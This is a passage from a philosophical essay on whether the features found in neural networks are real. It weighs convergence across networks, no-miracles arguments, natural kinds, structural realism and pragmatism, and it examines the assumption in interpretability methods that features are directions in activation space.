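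In April 2026, a critic of these hypotheses generalised this worry. The critic accepts that networks converge, but thinks they converge on the human-scale world as human instruments record it. Cameras capture the light that human eyes see, and people choose what to photograph and write about. Adding medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people designed the instruments that produce them, using theories they already held. Physics may not provide a single way to divide up the world either, since it uses different theories at different scales and they don't always fit together.

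This is a strong objection to the idea that every intelligent learner would end up with the same concepts, but a weaker one to the reality of what networks find. People designed the thermometer with a theory in mind, and it responds to very little besides temperature, but temperatures don't depend on people. Dogs would differ from cats even if nobody photographed either. Networks might therefore detect some of the many real divisions that exist. To show that they do, researchers would have to separate those divisions from the grey borders, which agreement doesn't do.

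They would also have to explain why a network's state represents dogs rather than dogs and foxes seen at dusk. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends theories on which content depends on function. If later layers use the state to choose the label "dog", and training penalised that label for foxes, then the state represents dogs and its response to a fox is a mistake. Older versions of these theories derived functions from evolution, and networks didn't evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning. This helps to explain the mistake about foxes, but it creates a problem for the Platonic hypothesis, because people's labels help to fix the content in an image classifier, and the state's function in a language model trained to predict text might be to track how people write about dogs.

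Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, raises a related doubt about using networks as instruments. Scientists who build a model normally decide which part of it stands for which part of the world, but nobody does this for a general-purpose network. Probes can show afterwards that the network uses information about a galaxy's mass. That helps explain the network, but it may not give scientists a representation of the galaxy that they can reason with. Kieval thinks designers can help with this by building theoretical knowledge of the subject into the architecture. This remedy is awkward for the convergence argument, because networks with the same theory built in would agree partly for that reason.

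### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists usually argue from the success of science. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make that success a miracle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this argument to neural networks twice.

One argument for realism begins by treating a network as a kind of theory, since networks condense data and predict new cases. They predict very well, which would be miraculous, according to this argument, if the representations inside them corresponded to nothing in the data, and hence to nothing in the world the data came from.

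The second application concerns a researcher's explanation of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suppose that every network that generalises contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher can't compare an explanation with this ideal directly. But suppose the explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer. Suppose also that the activations carry information about some property, that the network uses this information, and that copying the activations into the network's processing of an input without the property makes the network process the input as if it had the property. It would then be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation", and that the ur-explanation is unique.

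Van Fraassen's well-known reply to the original argument is that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones succeed. Training similarly keeps changing a network's weights as long as they predict badly. This explains why people have successful networks, but not why a network goes on succeeding with photographs it has never seen. To do that, it must have learned some regularity that also holds in the new photographs.

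The regularity a network has found might not be the one researchers have in mind. If nearly all photographs of wolves show snow, a network that detects snow will recognise most new photographs of wolves. Its snow feature corresponds to something in the photographs and explains its success, but the network has no feature for wolves. Success therefore supports the claim that a network has found some pattern in the data, but doesn't show which one.

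*Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017) treats the same success as a threat to realism. Learning algorithms predict well without providing any account of what exists, so good predictions may not require a true one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would answer that the network's structure implicitly contains such an account and that researchers can extract it. This reply depends largely on whether their second argument works.

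That argument works only if wrong explanations rarely pass the tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate explanations are correct, and all 10 pass along with 5% of the others, or about 50. An explanation that passes then has only a 17% chance of being correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that earlier versions of the no-miracles argument overlooked such base rates, and they cite a version that avoids the mistake, but the strength of the argument still depends on how many candidates are wrong.

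Méloux and colleagues found thousands of rival explanations for even a tiny network, which counts against assuming that every network has a single underlying explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Researchers can prefer simpler explanations, but that doesn't always leave only one.

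Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that their argument could explain the Platonic hypothesis, because better predictors would all approach the true structure of the process that generated the data. If so, agreement among accurate networks adds little to the case for realism, since their accuracy already gives us reason to expect it. The structure they approach may also partly reflect human choices, such as what photographers chose to photograph.

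### Natural kinds of network component

A more modest realism makes no claim about the world outside the network. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism holds together. Tigers tend to have stripes, large canine teeth and a solitary way of life, but no single property is essential, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The properties go together because tigers share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. This also makes the category useful, because someone who sees only the stripes can predict the teeth.

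Curve detectors look like a kind in this sense, since their responses, their incoming weights and their uses in later layers occur together. Training might be the mechanism that keeps these properties together. Simon and colleagues list common representations among the regularities that a theory of training should explain.

Shared training weakens the case for objective divisions in the world, because it could make networks agree on an artefact. But if features are natural kinds, shared training may be the mechanism that Boyd's account requires, and it need not make them artefacts any more than common ancestry makes tigers artefacts. The networks don't need to be independent to support this kind of realism. Li and colleagues' four networks differed only in their random seed, so their agreement is weak evidence about the world, but it is good evidence that one training procedure reliably produces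 certain components.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the Platonic hypothesis, natural latents and the theory of natural kinds as versions of the idea that learners develop the same concepts. But a component can belong to a natural kind even if it represents nothing real, as with a feature for unicorns.

The two forms of realism also lead to different predictions. If dog detectors exist because networks train on people's photographs, they should change or vanish when the training changes enough, but they should survive if they reflect a division that any learner would find. The low universality of Mahner and colleagues' faces-only model is weak evidence for the first prediction.

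To show that curve detectors are a natural kind and don't just share a label, researchers should be able to find a neuron that responds to curves in a new network and predict its incoming weights and how later layers use it before looking at either. The replication that Olah and colleagues called for would test this, but most comparisons between networks match only the responses.

The mechanism also has to be in the network. Mesosomes had a typical appearance, and chemical fixation reliably produced them, so they may well be a kind by Boyd's standard, even though they are laboratory artefacts. Training a sparse autoencoder to use few directions could similarly produce, reliably, a feature that the network doesn't have. Researchers can test for this as Nanninga did, by keeping the specimen the same and changing how they prepare it.

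### Structure without individual features

Physicists have often kept a theory's equations after they stopped believing in the objects it described. In the early nineteenth century Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light glass reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. There is no such ether, but his equations survived in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. The philosopher John Worrall used this case to defend structural realism. According to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), structural realists believe in the relations that a theory's mathematics expresses but remain sceptical about its entities.

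Structural realism fits some of the evidence from networks well. Agreement about nearest neighbours held up better than agreement about exact distances, and Gerasimov and colleagues found subspaces that recurred even when the individual features in them did not. A structural realist would accept the neighbours and the subspaces as real, and treat the list of features as a choice of coordinates, like the grid on a map.

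The algebra of a sparse autoencoder shows how free that choice can be. It rebuilds activations as $Dz$, apart from a constant, and for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$Dz = (DR)(R^{-1}z)$$

so the features in $DR$, with suitably adjusted coefficients, give exactly the same reconstruction. Psychologists face the same problem in factor analysis, which explains people's test scores by a few underlying factors such as verbal ability. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's complaint that investigators name their factors and then assume "that these factors have a reality of their own". Everitt thought latent variables could still be extremely helpful.

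However, some coordinates give shorter descriptions than others. Suppose an input has strength 5 along one feature and 0 along another at right angles to it. If both axes turn by 45 degrees, the strengths become 3.54 and 3.54, so the new description needs two features instead of one. If the original description stays this short for nearly every input, that is some reason to prefer it. But this shortness is a property of the data, and the network's computation may not depend on it.

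In some layers, the network's computation depends on particular axes. InceptionV1 replaces negative sums with zero, one neuron at a time, so sums of 3 and −3 become 3 and 0. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same two sums would be 0 and 4.24, and replacing negative values would change nothing. We therefore have more reason to think individual features are real when they coincide with neurons, as curve detectors do, than when they are directions a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer without such an operation. Believing only in structure seems too cautious for curve detectors.

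Structural realism also risks saying too little. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that if we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among some things, we know hardly more than how many things there are, because a suitable relation can always be defined. Comparisons between networks escape this objection because researchers match the inputs in advance. They test whether a picture's caption has the same neighbours as the picture. If they shuffled the captions, the agreement would fall to chance. So the structure consists of relations among particular photographs and captions, and it may differ for other photographs and captions.

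*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* proposes a standard that fits this view. It would judge a representation by what stays the same under changes and by which questions about interventions it can be used to answer. The standard would not require the representation to recover one correct set of axes, so two different sets of features could both meet it.

### Features as useful descriptions

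Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained with different random seeds and concluded that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. They don't expect the search to end in one complete list.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that an instrumentalist in psychology may deny that beliefs and desires are real and still use them to predict what a person will do. Someone who treats features the same way needs neither independence among networks nor a theory of content. Agreement still has some value, because a description that works for several networks saves researchers from starting again with each one.

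The description still has to work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy measures and avoid asking whether their findings generalise. Anyone who calls a feature useful should therefore say what for, since some features, like the one for invented names, are useful for detection but not for control.

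The DeepMind researcher who doubts the strong feature hypothesis gives further reasons not to treat a list of features as a full account of a network, one being that a system's behaviour can reflect knowledge that isn't represented anywhere in particular. A chess program may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, without any internal variable that represents why the move is better. A network might similarly use many small heuristics to follow the rule for moving knights, none of which is a feature for that rule.

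Another reason is that some variables make sense only inside a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Anyone who labels features by looking at the inputs that activate them would probably misunderstand a feature that works like this counter. The researcher also found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one task, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested a narrower meaning. A feature's meaning may depend on how the rest of the network uses it.

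These arguments are convincing against the claim that a list of features could explain everything a network does, but they don't show that any particular feature is unreal. The counter supports the kind of realism Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend, since it is a real variable in the computation even though it has no counterpart in the world. Agreement among networks can't show that a list of features would explain everything, because researchers can only compare the features they have found, and knowledge spread over many small habits would be missing from every list.

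### Agreement that takes directions for granted

Van Fraassen objected that each of Perrin's determinations already assumed that matter consists of molecules. Measurements of features rest on assumptions too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, though they are realists, acknowledge that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. Probes, mean differences and steering along a vector don't require the assumption that few features are active at once, but they all treat a feature as a direction.

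Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle, and adds two days by rotating the circle two-sevenths of a turn. The network has one circular feature and no separate feature for Monday. A researcher who subtracts the mean of the other days' points from Monday's point will still get a direction, which points from the centre of the circle to Monday. If all the days are equally common, the best linear probe points the same way, by symmetry. A sparse autoencoder that uses one direction per input can rebuild all seven points perfectly from seven directions, one of which is Monday's.

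The three methods would agree perfectly, with cosines of 1, and the researcher might conclude that the network has seven features. Their agreement is good evidence that Monday has its own position in the activations, but not that the network computes with a Monday direction, because the methods would have returned that direction whether or not it does. Paulo and Belrose raise the related possibility that autoencoders with different seeds disagree partly because they break up such curved features differently.

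To test the assumption itself, researchers need an experiment that could contradict it. They could set the activations to a point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday, which the network never produces on its own, and have it add two days. If the network adds days by rotating around the circle, the result should lie halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. If it instead has seven separate features, each active only close to its own day, there is no reason to expect this result.
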